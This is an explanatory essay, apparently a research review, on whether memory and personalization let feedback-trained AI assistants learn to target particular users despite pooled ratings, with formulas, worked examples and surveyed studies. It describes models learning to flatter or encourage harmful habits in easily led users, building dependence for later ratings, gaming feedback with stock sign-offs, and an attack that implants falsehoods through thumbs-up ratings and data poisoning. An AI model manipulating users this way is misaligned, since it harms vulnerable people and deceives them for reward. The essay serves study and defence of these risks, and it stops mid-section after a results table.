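# Whether memory and personalization let an AI assistant target individual users despite pooled feedback

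## How one assistant learns from many users and remembers each of them

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Meta AI run on large language models, programs that compute which words are likely to follow a given text. Developers train these models further on many people's reactions to their replies, producing a single model that serves everyone. Some assistants also keep notes on each user and add them to the model's input when that user returns, which lets the shared model tell users apart. It is therefore an open question whether pooled feedback can teach the model to treat particular users differently to get better ratings, even though one might expect training on everyone's reactions to give little reward for influencing any one person.

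Suppose two men send an assistant the same message, saying that they have smoked for twenty-five years and find their jobs stressful, and asking whether it is too late to quit. The first man's stored profile says he makes his own decisions, while the second's says he tends to follow suggestions without questioning them. The same model answers both, and its inputs differ only in that line or two about character. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, wrote profiles of this kind for simulated users of a therapy chatbot and trained a model on those users' approval. The trained model encouraged harmful habits in users whose profiles described them as easily led, and gave the others sound advice.

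In that experiment, a user is *gameable* if harmful means can get them to give good feedback. *Targeting* means using a tactic only on some users, recognized from their context, because it earns better feedback from them. Training that rewards different replies in different contexts is enough to produce targeting, even if the model doesn't want anything.

### The training loop

A trained model acts as a rule that gives each possible reply y a probability, given everything in its input x. Researchers call this rule a *policy* and write it π(y | x). The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts.

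In each round of training, the model replies to inputs, and a person or a program rates the replies. The developer pools ratings from many conversations, and an algorithm changes the model's weights to make highly rated replies more probable and poorly rated ones less so. The next round starts from the changed model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's procedure in nearly these terms and adds that the rating combines several reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe, and whether users like it. The choice of signals and the weight given to each shape the model's behavior.

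A well-documented early version is InstructGPT, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, built from GPT-3. Their labelers ranked between four and nine replies to each prompt. From the rankings the researchers trained a *reward model*, a second network that takes in a prompt and a reply and puts out one number, r(x, y), as its prediction of how people would rate that reply. Wherever a labeler preferred reply y₊ to reply y₋, training lowers the loss

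−log σ( r(x, y₊) − r(x, y₋) )

in which σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. The loss is small when the preferred reply scores far above the other. Ouyang and colleagues then trained the policy to raise the average value of

r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

where π₀ is the model as it stood before this stage and β sets the penalty for drifting away from it. (A variant also mixed in some of the original training text.)

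In practice, "pooling" means that the researchers average both expressions over the whole dataset, so no rater has a separate objective. Neither expression contains a symbol for the user, so the user can affect the reply only through x. In InstructGPT's training, x contained little information about individual users, because the researchers filtered personally identifiable information out of the prompts and took at most 200 prompts from any one user account.

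### Who gives the ratings

About 40 paid contractors rated InstructGPT's outputs, after the researchers had screened them with a test and given them detailed instructions. They agreed with one another about 73 percent of the time. To find out how much the reward model had just learned the tastes of particular people, Ouyang and colleagues divided the contractors into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth. The reward models predicted the preferences of contractors they had not been trained on 69.6 percent of the time, compared with 72.4 percent for those they had. Most of what the models had learned was therefore common to the contractors, at least among people chosen and instructed in the same way.

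Much of the pooled feedback can come from a few people. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023) point out in *Personalisation within bounds* that five contractors supplied half of the data in one published dataset, and about 20 workers supplied 80 percent in another.

Users can also rate the replies they receive, usually with a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down or an emoji. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a model on these ratings. Meta AI users can leave a heart on a reply, which they do for about 0.1 percent of messages. The researchers collected a million examples from live traffic, raised the share with a heart to 10 percent, and trained a reward model to estimate the probability that a reply would receive one. They then optimized a single policy for all users against that estimate and two reward models for helpfulness and safety,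 trained on annotators' judgments. In a live test, the version that gave hearts the most weight received 28 percent more of them than the version that gave them none.

Such a pool is enormous, but it doesn't sample users or conversations evenly. Hearts cluster in emotional conversations with the chatbot, recommendations and personal writing, and people often leave one to close the chat. Han and colleagues report that heavy optimization produced a model that kept signing off with phrases like "Bye! Sending Love!". This amounts to a fairly crude form of feedback gaming, since the model could use the same sign-off on everyone.

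Explicit reactions are scarce, so researchers have looked for substitutes. Han and colleagues mention the tone of the user's next message and whether the user returns the following day. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) reports an experiment in which 59 paid participants asked language models 1,336 multi-turn questions while researchers recorded their mouse movements and, by webcam, where they looked. Adding these data raised a reward model's accuracy from 55 to 64 percent. Participants' gaze and mouse habits varied greatly, so such signals carry information about the person as well as the reply.

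A reward model predicts one of these kinds of rating. Developers need these predictions because the policy writes far more replies in training than people could rate. If the reward model receives only the current message and the reply, it must give that reply the same score for every user, so the policy gains nothing in training by treating users differently. The Meta reward model also receives up to ten turns of the preceding conversation, in which a user may well have revealed a lot about themselves.

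### How the user gets into the input

*User context* is information about the user that the assistant's software places in the model's input. The simplest kind is the custom instruction, a standing note from the user about what the assistant should take into account. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions*, these instructions apply to all chats. According to *Set custom instructions*, from the French AI company Mistral, they go into the context alongside the prompt, attached files and other material.

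Memory differs in that the user doesn't have to write it. Either the model makes notes during a conversation or a separate process makes them afterwards. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) saw the instructions for ChatGPT's first version of memory. They gave the model a tool called "bio", and any text the model sent to it appeared in the model's context in later conversations. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a newer system, in which a background process reads many past chats, writes a summary of the user and updates it over time. For example, it changes "going to Singapore in July" to say that the trip has already happened.

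The system then has to supply these notes to the model. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* compares this with custom instructions and states that relevant information from past conversations may be added to new ones. Willison found that ChatGPT automatically put details of earlier conversations at the start of each new one, while Claude had two search tools it could call when it needed something from an old chat. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the assistant now looks for personal context when that is likely to improve a response, and may use files and connected apps such as Gmail as well as chats and saved memories.

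Each route adds text to x. If m is the message and c is the user context, the policy is π(y | m, c), and two users who send the same m can receive quite different replies because their c differs. A shared model that behaves this way is a *user-conditioned policy*. Users mostly want this behavior. OpenAI gives the example of a diver who asks what to buy for automatic flash metering underwater. Without memory, the model returns a general checklist and leaves the diver to work out compatibility. With memory, it names the diver's camera, housing and two strobes, and recommends a specific trigger.

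OpenAI states that it may use chats and remembered information from personal accounts to improve its models if the user has left the relevant setting on. It does not do so by default for business and education workspaces. OpenAI does not state whether the training input for a rated reply includes the user's stored memories. This matters because ratings can teach a model to treat users differently based on their memories only if the training inputs contain memories or something similar.

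### One set of weights or many

Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, define a personalized model as one in which the probability of the next word depends on both the preceding words and the user, written p(wₜ | w₍<t₎, Uᵢ). They list several ways to make the model's predictions depend on the user. A developer can put text about the user into the prompt without changing the weights, add a retrieval component that fetches personal information from outside the model, or fine-tune the weights on one individual's feedback.

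The last of these gives each user their own model, or at least part of one. For instance, a developer can train an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights, for one person and attach it to the common model. That person's feedback then trains their adapter without being diluted by other users' feedback. Williams and colleagues expect targeting to get worse with this arrangement, though they did not test it.

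Memory and custom instructions personalize replies without changing the model's weights. The weights are the same for every user and encode a general rule about which replies suit which contexts, while the input supplies information about the particular user. Adjusting to a user in this way is called *in-context adaptation*. For example, a model adapts in context when it leaves the bacon out of a recipe because a memory records that the user is vegetarian. But the model learns how to adapt during training, which is influenced by ratings pooled from many users. If users with a certain kind of profile gave high ratings to reassurance over thousands of conversations, the model may reassure the next user with such a profile, even one who has never rated anything.

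### What training can reward

*Sycophancy* is agreeing with or flattering a user when the situation calls for correction or disagreement. It does not depend on memory. A model can use the same tactic on everyone by agreeing with whatever each user seems to believe, even though its replies will differ. Sycophancy becomes targeting when the model flatters users who rate it higher for flattery and corrects those who would rate it lower for doing so.

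How ambitious a tactic can be depends on the *credit horizon*, which is how far ahead training counts later feedback towards an earlier reply. For InstructGPT the horizon was one reply, because each episode ended once the model had answered a prompt and received a score. A reply therefore got no reward for making the user more trusting the following week. A horizon of a session or many sessions would allow training to reward that effect. The choice of feedback signal can also bring in longer-term effects indirectly. Han and colleagues chose the heart partly because users who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to still be active in the second week.

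Long horizons matter most where the system can change the people it learns from. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) define *auto-induced distributional shift* as a change that a learning system causes in its own future inputs. In their example, a news recommender can become more accurate by predicting clicks better, or by changing its users so that their clicks are easier to predict. The shift need not be bad. For example, a collision alarm that works well also changes the data it will receive. An assistant with memory can also cause this shift through its stored context, because its replies influence what users say later, and some of that is stored and used in future conversations.

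Williams and colleagues note that a model generally has no information about the paid annotator who will judge its reply, so it can learn only tricks that work on average across annotators. Annotators who chat with the model themselves are an exception, since they reveal something about themselves. The *dilution argument* applies similar reasoning to users. When feedback from a very large number of people trains one set of weights, a tactic that wins over one person and puts off the rest lowers the average rating, so training will discourage it. Pooling feedback should therefore remove, or at least greatly weaken, any incentive to target an individual.

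## What averaging over users dilutes, and what user context restores

The dilution argument combines three claims: a single person's ratings barely change the model's weights, training reinforces a tactic only if it increases reward on average across users, and a rare group of users supplies too little of the data for the model to learn anything specific to them. Any of these can be true while the others are false, and user context affects each differently.

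### Three claims about dilution

According to *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025), developers commonly assume that aggregation will dilute any one person's biased or malicious ratings, which is partly why they regard training on user feedback as low-risk. The paper tests this assumption with an attack. A user asks the model to flip a coin and, depending on the result, give either a true statement or a false one, for instance about an invented animal called a wag. The user gives the false statement a thumbs-up whenever it appears. The coin flip makes the false statement likely enough to appear, while leaving room for training to make it more likely.

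To estimate the most this kind of training could implant, the researchers put 200 such examples directly into a training set of 2,000. The trained model chose the falsehood in 97 percent of multiple-choice trials and stated it in 93 percent of its answers to open questions, while its score on a general knowledge test hardly changed. Hillel and colleagues report that hundreds of interactions through the ordinary user interface can also implant falsehoods. But their attacker supplied a tenth of a very small pool, so the experiment doesn't show that one person could do the same to a pool of millions. The claim is probably right for someone who leaves an occasional thumbs-up.

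It is also largely irrelevant to targeting, because a model can learn a tactic from other users with similar profiles.

The claim about averages is more directly relevant to targeting. Williams and colleagues accept it for paid annotators but argue that it fails for users, because a profile or conversation gives the model information about the person who will judge the reply.

The survey *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) predicts that training on pooled preferences will cause "minority erasure when rare but important preferences are smoothed away". The survey treats this as a harm because the minority loses something it needs, but under the dilution argument the smoothing also offers protection, since a tactic that works only on a minority should disappear along with that minority's other preferences.

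### The best policy without and with user context

Let m be the user's message, y the model's reply and R the rating that the reply receives. R depends on who the user is as well as on m and y. If the model receives only the message, training on ratings aims to maximize

Σₘ P(m) Σᵧ π(y | m) E[R | m, y]

where P(m) is the share of conversations with message m, and E[R | m, y] is the average rating of reply y over everyone who sends that message. Individual users have dropped out of the expression. The best policy answers each message with the reply that has the highest average rating. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, reach the same result for a population made up of several types of user. When a system can't observe a user's type, they conclude, the natural goal for a single policy is the mean reward across types.

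Training on comparisons between replies only approximates this mean. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that a standard reward model ranks replies by their *Borda count*, the average probability that a randomly chosen rater prefers a reply to the alternatives. The Borda count ignores how strongly raters prefer one reply to another. Suppose all users rate honesty at 0.5, while 60 percent rate flattery at 0.55 and 40 percent rate it at 0.1. Flattery averages 0.37, below honesty's 0.5, but it wins 60 percent of the comparisons, so the reward model would favor it for everyone. Shirali and colleagues show that no method can recover the true mean from anonymous comparisons alone.

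The approximation may still be fairly good. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model against a reward model built from people's ratings. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (2026) finds that RLHF can produce a model almost as useful on average as the best possible one when the training data resemble the model's outputs before this stage. The loss is moderate unless the data and those outputs differ extremely. The claim that a tactic must be rewarded on average therefore holds reasonably well for a model with no information about its users. That claim rules out targeting individual users, though a tactic that appeals mildly to a majority can still spread to everyone.

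Now add the user context c to the input. The objective becomes

Σₘ,꜀ P(m, c) Σᵧ π(y | m, c) E[R | m, c, y]

The sum still pools everyone's ratings, but the average inside it covers only users who send m and have context c. The probabilities π(y | m, c) for a given m and c appear in only one term of the outer sum, so the policy can maximize each term separately without lowering the others. P(m, c) multiplies every candidate reply's rating in a term by the same positive number, so it doesn't change which reply ranks first. A context that occurs once in ten thousand conversations therefore gets its own best reply, just as the most common context does.

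Developers usually add the penalty for drifting away from the earlier model π₀. Writing r(m, c, y) for the average rating E[R | m, c, y], the objective within one context is

Σᵧ π(y | m, c) [ r(m, c, y) − β log( π(y | m, c) / π₀(y | m, c) ) ]

Moving r inside the logarithm turns this into

β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π\*)

with

π\*(y | m, c) = π₀(y | m, c) · exp( r(m, c, y) / β ) / Z

Here Z is the number that makes the probabilities in π\* add up to one. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is never negative and equals zero only when the two are identical, so the best policy is π\* itself. The frequency of c does not appear in this solution. Shirali and colleagues give the solution for the general case and note that, in theory, averaging over prompts does not affect it.

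### A worked example

Suppose an honest reply earns an average rating of 0.5 from every user. A flattering reply earns 0.9 from gameable users, who are 2 percent of the population, and 0.1 from everyone else. If the model can't tell users apart, flattering them all earns

0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.1 = 0.116

and honesty wins easily. When the chance that a user is gameable is p, flattery earns 0.1 + 0.8p on average, which exceeds 0.5 once p exceeds 0.5.

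Now suppose the stored profiles contain a cue found in 90 percent of gameable users and 1 percent of others. Of 10,000 users, 200 are gameable, and 180 of them have the cue. Another 98 of the remaining 9,800 users also have it. A user with the cue therefore has a 180/278, or about 65 percent, chance of being gameable, and flattery now scores higher than honesty.

| Information in the input | Chance that the user is gameable | Average rating of flattery | Better reply |
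|---|---|---|---|
| None about the user | 2% | 0.116 | Honest |
| Cue present | 65% | 0.618 | Flattering |
| Cue absent | 0.2% | 0.102 | Honest |
| Weaker cue present (90% of gameable users, 5% of others) | 27% | 0.315 | Honest |

The weaker cue fails because most people who have it are not gameable. The formula therefore depends on the proportion of gameable users within a context, even though it does not depend on how common the context is. Williams and colleagues similarly point out that when a model is unsure whether a user is gameable, the expected reward for harmful behavior depends on how common gameable users are.

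The strength a cue needs is easiest to see in odds. If 2 percent of users are gameable, the odds that a given user is gameable are 1 to 49. The stronger cue is 90 times as common among gameable users as among others, so it raises those odds to 90 to 49, which is better than even. If only 0.2 percent of users were gameable, the same cue would raise the chance to just 15 percent, and two independent cues of that strength would raise it to 94 percent. A long history can contain many cues, but real cues overlap, so they add less than independent ones would.

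The threshold also depends on how much other users dislike the tactic. If they rated flattery at 0.4 instead of 0.1, flattering a user would raise the expected rating once the chance that the user was gameable passed 20 percent, and the weaker cue would be enough. Training could therefore more easily produce targeted mild flattery than targeted use of a tactic that most people find offensive.

Flattering every user who shows the stronger cue raises the average rating from 0.5 to about 0.503. A developer watching that average would hardly notice the change. Out of 10,000 users, 278 receive the flattery, and 98 of them aren't gameable and would have preferred the honest reply.

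The penalty weakens this effect when the evidence about the user is uncertain. Suppose the original model flatters 1 percent of the time and β is 0.05. The formula raises the probability of flattery to 97 percent if the context makes it certain that the user is gameable, but only to about 10 percent for a user with the stronger cue, who is probably gameable. A larger β would lower both figures, but the penalty doesn't protect small groups more than large ones.

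### Share against number of examples

The formulas describe the best possible policy, and training may stop well short of it. They also assume that a model's replies in one context don't constrain its replies in another, but a real model uses the same weights in every context. A group's size can matter for both reasons.

Each context influences the weights in proportion to how often it occurs in training. Even if every context had separate weights, a group that makes up 2 percent of the data would receive only a fiftieth of the updates. Shared weights add interference, because low ratings from the other 98 percent discourage flattery for everyone until the model distinguishes gameable users from the rest. Flattering replies then become rarer, so the model has fewer chances to learn that some users reward them.

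A larger pool works against this dilution because it gives the model more examples from a rare group of users, even when the group's share stays the same. If the model flatters in 1 percent of conversations and 2 percent of users are gameable, about one conversation in 5,000 involves flattering a gameable user. A thousand rated conversations would probably contain no such case, but a million, the size of the sample that Han and colleagues drew from Meta AI's traffic, would contain about 200.

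Williams and colleagues argue that the number of examples matters, not their share of the training data. A language model can talk about Paris without 5 percent of its data being about Paris, and they argue that it can likewise learn to target gameable users who supply less than 5 percent. It needs enough examples and some way to tell those users from the rest. The second requirement may be fairly easy to meet, because a language model has already learned from ordinary text to recognize many human traits. Feedback then only has to connect a tactic to a distinction the model can already make.

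The way developers select training examples can also offset the dilution from averaging over users. Williams and colleagues trained on the highest- and lowest-scoring sixteenths of conversations. If a developer applied this selection to a mixed pool of users, and gameable users gave the highest scores when flattered, those flattering conversations could be up to sixteen times as common among the positive examples as in the pool.

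The best outside support comes from research on *data poisoning*, in which an attacker plants harmful examples in the training data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that 250 poisoned documents compromised models ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters about equally, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning. These attacks closely resemble targeting because they plant a *backdoor*, a behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular cue. But an attacker can choose a distinctive cue and use it consistently, while the cues that set gameable users apart are likely to be noisier.

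There is also evidence that a dataset's share of the training mixture can matter. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, mixed invented biographies into web text and tested how many the trained models had memorized. A model with 70 million parameters memorized almost none when biographies made up 25 percent of the mixture or less, and began to improve steadily only above 30 percent. Longer training barely helped. At 20 percent, the model had still memorized almost none after training on each biography about 3,000 times.

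Gu and colleagues attribute this to limited capacity. A small model lowers its error most by devoting its capacity to the web text, and the biographies become worth storing only when they are common enough. The threshold falls as models grow, so it should be much lower for the models behind commercial assistants. Connecting a kind of profile with a kind of reply should also take far less capacity than memorizing 320,000 biographies. However, the researchers found similar thresholds when they taught small models a compact rule, calculating the slope of a line, so a simple tactic may also have a threshold.

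Being a small share of users seems to give a group little protection when the model and the feedback pool are large and the cues that identify the group are clear. A very rare group with only subtle cues could still be too hard for the model to learn about.

### Types of user and individual users

Pooled ratings can show that flattery works on users with a certain kind of profile, because many people share it. One person's full combination of traits may occur only once, so pooled ratings can't directly show what works on that person, though pooled training can still lead an assistant to target that person in less direct ways.

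One is to combine what the model has learned about each of her traits. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, study this idea by writing the reward for person i as

rᵢ(τ) = ⟨ψ(τ), θᵢ⟩

where τ is a conversation, ψ turns it into a short list of features, and θᵢ lists how much person i values each feature. The angle brackets mean that one multiplies the two lists item by item and adds the results. Everyone's feedback helps to determine ψ, and only the few numbers in θᵢ are specific to the person. When a new user arrives, the method keeps ψ fixed and estimates θ from that user's own feedback.

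In this arrangement, pooling makes it easier to adapt to individuals, because one person's ratings would be too few to build a good reward model from scratch. Park and colleagues also study a version that groups similar people into clusters, which provides more data for each estimate but causes errors wherever the members of a cluster differ.

An assistant that relies on memory does not store a θ for each user, though in-context adaptation could have a similar effect. The parallel is loose because a language model may not combine the evidence correctly.

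Pooled training could also teach a general rule for finding out what works, such as "try flattery, and continue if the user responds well." The rule is the same for everyone but leads to different treatment for different people. In the worked example, trying flattery on an unknown user lowers the average rating of the first reply by 0.384. Each later reply gains 0.4 if the user turns out to be gameable, but only 2 percent of users are, so the average gain is 0.008 per reply. Training would therefore favor the trial only if more than 48 further replies follow and their ratings are credited to the first one. The initial loss would be smaller with a milder compliment, or with a user whose profile already contained a cue.

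Often no trial is needed, because people reveal a great deal about themselves unprompted. Williams and colleagues used stored profiles partly to represent what a model could learn during a very long conversation. Turning off memory therefore removes only some of the user context.

### A reward model without user context

Perhaps the best defense of the dilution argument is that developers can leave user context out of the reward model's input. The policy may then receive memories and profiles, but the score is r(m, y), with no c in it, and the best policy becomes

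π\*(y | m, c) ∝ π₀(y | m, c) · exp( r(m, y) / β )

where ∝ means "is proportional to". In the worked example, such a user-blind reward model would predict a rating of 0.116 for flattery whatever the user's profile contained. Training would discourage flattery for gameable users as well, and any remaining difference in treatment would have to come from the original model π₀. This restores the averaging that user context had removed.

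The safeguard is weaker if the message reveals what kind of person wrote it. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, point out that when users write the prompts and then rate the replies, the people rating one kind of reply may differ systematically from those rating another. In their example, medical experts ask about niche topics and also prefer detailed, technical answers. A reward model can then learn the experts' preference from the topic alone. Similarly, if gameable users tend to ask for permission to do something harmful, the reward model's average for replies to such requests will come mostly from them. A reward model that also receives earlier turns of the conversation, as Meta's does, has more evidence about what kind of user is writing.

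Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested a related problem with simulated raters, some of whom valued helpfulness and others harmlessness. When each group had rated only its own kind of prompt, the reward models' accuracy fell to just below 55 percent on the other kind, where guessing would give 50. Accuracy rose as the researchers mixed the prompts more evenly between the groups. Assigning prompts to raters at random therefore makes a reward model more dependable. It should also help against targeting, since someone other than the message's author would judge the reply. Developers can do this with paid annotators, but not with thumbs-up ratings that users leave in their own conversations.

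The reply can also carry user context into the reward model. If it begins "Since you live alone and your sister has stopped calling", the reward model receives those facts even though the developer withheld the user's profile.

Some training methods have no separate reward model from which a developer could hide user context. Williams and colleagues used one of these, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which adjusts the policy directly from examples labeled good or bad. Shirali and colleagues describe the policy in another, Direct Preference Optimization, as having an *induced reward*, β log(π/π₀), which depends on everything in the policy's input. To make training user-blind with such methods, a developer has to remove the user context from the training examples.

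Leaving out user context can also harm users whose needs differ from the majority's. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps high school students apply to college and learns from its customers' feedback. Most customers come from high-income families and prefer other content to information about the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students. Training therefore makes the chatbot mention the grant less to everyone, which slightly helps the majority and badly harms the students who need it. A score that took income into account could reward the chatbot for telling those students about the grant.

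The same holds for ordinary conveniences. A user-blind reward model gives a recipe without bacon the same score whether or not the user is vegetarian. The original model may still leave the bacon out because it already follows notes about the user, but feedback can't teach it to do so more reliably. The mathematics has no term that separates a need the user would endorse from a weakness the model can exploit. Developers who want better personalization therefore have a reason to give the reward model information about the user, and some training methods are designed to do so.

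A possible middle course is to use reward models that estimate a spread of possible scores for each reply instead of a single number, as Siththaranjan and colleagues propose. A wide spread suggests that something missing from the input, such as the rater's identity, affects the ratings, and the developer can then lower that reply's score. If a message alone implied a 65 percent chance that its author was gameable, flattery would average 0.618 with a standard deviation of 0.38. Subtracting one standard deviation leaves about 0.24, and the honest reply would again score higher. In the researchers' tests on *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, the method greatly reduced the reward model's preference for harmful replies. Applying it to targeted flattery is an extrapolation, and it would fail if the message identified gameable users almost perfectly, because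 the scores would then hardly vary.

### Five conditions

Pooled feedback can teach a shared model to target users if the first four of these conditions hold. The fifth applies only to changing people over time.

1. **The model receives user context.** The context doesn't have to mention the user's weakness, as long as it contains something that tends to go with it.

2. **Feedback depends on the user.** Some people have to rate the tactic above the honest reply while others rate it below. If everyone preferred flattery, training would produce a model that flatters everyone.

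3. **Training examples keep the context.** Deleting stored memories from the examples before training breaks the link between user and rating, except where the conversation contains the same information.

4. **The score reflects the context.** Either the user's own rating trains the policy directly, or the reward model receives enough information to predict different ratings for different users.

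5. **Credit spans sessions.** Training can reinforce a reply for making someone more dependent on the assistant only if the credit horizon reaches the later sessions in which that dependence brings better ratings. Exploiting a susceptibility that the user already has requires no such horizon, since the reward can arrive with the first rating.

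## Simulated recommenders that see who the user is

The credit horizon can change which reply training favors, as in this example of a user with two sessions. A careful reply in the first session gets a rating of 0.5, and the second session also gets 0.5. A reply that builds dependence gets 0.4 at first, but the second session gets 0.8. The careful reply scores higher, 0.5 to 0.4, if training credits the first reply only with its own session's rating, but the reply that builds dependence scores higher, 1.2 to 1.0, if training counts both sessions. A million such users would multiply all these totals by a million, so the size of the pool doesn't change which reply scores higher.

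Many methods fall between these two rules and multiply later ratings by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The reply that builds dependence then scores higher if 0.4 + 0.8γ > 0.5 + 0.5γ, which is true for any γ above one third.

User context matters here, as it did for a single session. If only 20 percent of users become dependent and the rest still give 0.5 in the second session, trying to build dependence in everyone earns 0.96 over the two sessions, less than the 1.0 for careful replies. In a group where 60 percent become dependent, the same approach earns 1.08. If the model can recognize that group from its context, two-session credit favors building dependence in that group and giving careful replies to everyone else.

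### Incentives that training can hide

Krueger and colleagues introduced the idea that a learning algorithm can hide or expose such incentives. They call an incentive *present* if a behavior would improve the system's performance. The incentive is *revealed* if the system, given enough capacity and training, would learn that behavior more often than chance, and *hidden* otherwise. In the two-session example, the incentive to build dependence is present under both credit rules, and per-session credit is meant to hide it.

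The researchers built two simple "unit tests" to find when hiding works. In one, a learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers that average zero, so its best guess for each is zero. But guessing above 0.5 for one of them removes all the randomness from the other at the next step, which makes later predictions easier. In the other test, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. If it cooperates, it loses half a point now and gains a full point at the next step, the same pattern as the reply that builds dependence. The agent's discount factor is zero, so it should ignore the later gain and defect.

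Ordinary training algorithms passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added *population-based training*, which trains many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best fifth. Large populations often failed, even though the reward had not changed.

One cause is that population-based training compares learners after their earlier actions have had time to affect their scores. Yet some populations failed even when learners were compared after every step. The researchers' explanation is that an agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated a moment ago, so its current score includes the benefit of its own past cooperation. To check this, they tried Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from experience, without a population. With a discount factor of zero and a starting point that favored the error, 10 of 30 runs still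 learned to cooperate most of the time.

An assistant could in principle acquire the same bias. If the model treats each user the same way in both sessions, the style that builds dependence gets ratings of 0.4 and 0.8, averaging 0.6, while the careful style averages 0.5. An algorithm that credits each reply only with its own rating, but doesn't account for whether the user was already dependent, would still favor building dependence. This extrapolates from the unit test, but it suggests that a short credit horizon is a weaker safeguard than it looks.

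### A shared news recommender

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. The recommender is a small neural network that takes a user's type as input and predicts which article that user will click. Clicks from all ten types of user train the same weights. Whenever the recommender ranks a topic first for a user, that type of user becomes more interested in it, and users who like what they see visit more often.

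The researchers ran 20 trials with population-based training and 20 without. Each trial had 20 learners, each with its own copy of the user population. With population-based training, the recommenders became accurate sooner, and users' interests changed faster and further. The mix of visitors also changed faster, and typically narrowed to a single type within a few hundred steps.

An accurate recommender shows people their favorite topics more often, so some of the extra drift comes from accuracy alone. Krueger and colleagues therefore compared learners at the same accuracy. Population-based training increased the drift only above 60 percent accuracy and reduced it at low accuracy, which suggests that only fairly accurate learners exploited the incentive.

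Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, reran the simulation with 100 random seeds and changed the score that decides which learners get copied. In one version, they calculated the score as if users' interests had never changed, so learners gained nothing by changing them. This reduced the drift in users' interests without a meaningful loss of accuracy. Some drift remained without this incentive, because people in the simulation always grow fonder of what they see, so even random recommendations shift their interests.

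The simulation shows that a recommender can change users even when clicks from ten types of user are pooled into one set of weights. It provides less evidence about targeting, since neither group of researchers reports whether the recommender used different tactics on different types.

### Whether serving many users works like context swapping

Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called *context swapping*, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. If a learner makes a sacrifice to change its environment, it has moved on by the time the benefit arrives, and another learner gets it. Population-based training copies learners based on their relative scores, so the sacrifice no longer makes a learner more likely to be copied. In the unit tests, swapping reduced the unwanted behavior nearly to the level seen in ordinary training. The main exception was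 a population of ten learners compared at every step, which still cooperated up to 20 percent of the time.

Context swapping failed in the news recommender. It slowed learning in runs without population-based training and did not significantly change the drift in runs with it. Krueger and colleagues believe the method doesn't suit this environment because the copies start with identical users but then diverge, so a good recommendation in one copy may be a poor one in another. In the rerun by Farquhar and colleagues, swapping slowed the drift at first but eventually increased it. Training in varied environments had made the networks more accurate, and accuracy itself causes drift. They also point out that each learner keeps returning to the same copies, so swapping weakens the incentive without removing it.

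Context swapping works because the learner that influences a user is not the one that later receives the higher rating. An assistant that serves millions of people has one set of weights, so when a user comes back a week later, the same model receives the higher rating, even if it has served many other people in between.

Swapping has a closer counterpart in the way developers compare two versions of a model. Suppose one version gives careful replies, the other builds dependence, and the second session's rating depends only on which version the user used first. If each user stays with one version, the version that builds dependence has the higher total rating, 1.2 to 1.0, as before. If the developer reassigns users at random before the second session, both versions get the same mix of users and average 0.65 in that session. The careful version then has the higher total, 1.15 to 1.05. None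 of these simulations tests such a comparison, but the arithmetic suggests that long trials with fixed groups of users could reveal an incentive that per-session training had hidden.

According to the memory benchmark *PersistBench* (2026), many assistants put all their stored notes about a user into each new session's prompt. Without such notes, a returning user can look much like a new one. Memory therefore lets the model reserve the early sacrifice for people likely to respond, and recognize later which of them have become dependent. It doesn't lengthen the credit horizon, since a developer can link one person's sessions through their account without it.

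Memory might also help in one way. The agent in the prisoner's dilemma couldn't observe its own previous move, so it could confuse the benefit of past cooperation with the value of cooperating now. If the stored context shows that a user already depends on the assistant, training can compare replies across users in the same state, and a reply gets no credit for dependence that was already there. These effects of memory are inferences too, because the simulated recommenders had no stored notes about their users.

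### Policies that read the user's history

A recommender can learn about a user from a record of their clicks, without being told the user's type. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) trained policies that received the history of what each simulated user had seen and chosen, along with running estimates of that user's preferences. Each policy was a single network that learned from many simulated users. The users' preferences could shift over time towards those they expected their feed to satisfy.

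The researchers trained one policy only on immediate engagement and another with a discount factor of 0.99. They then scored users' choices by the users' preferences at the time and, separately, by their initial preferences.

| Training | Total engagement | Same choices, scored by initial preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement only | 5.71 | 1.99 |
| Long horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 |
| Long horizon, with a penalty for shifting preferences | 5.28 | 6.21 |

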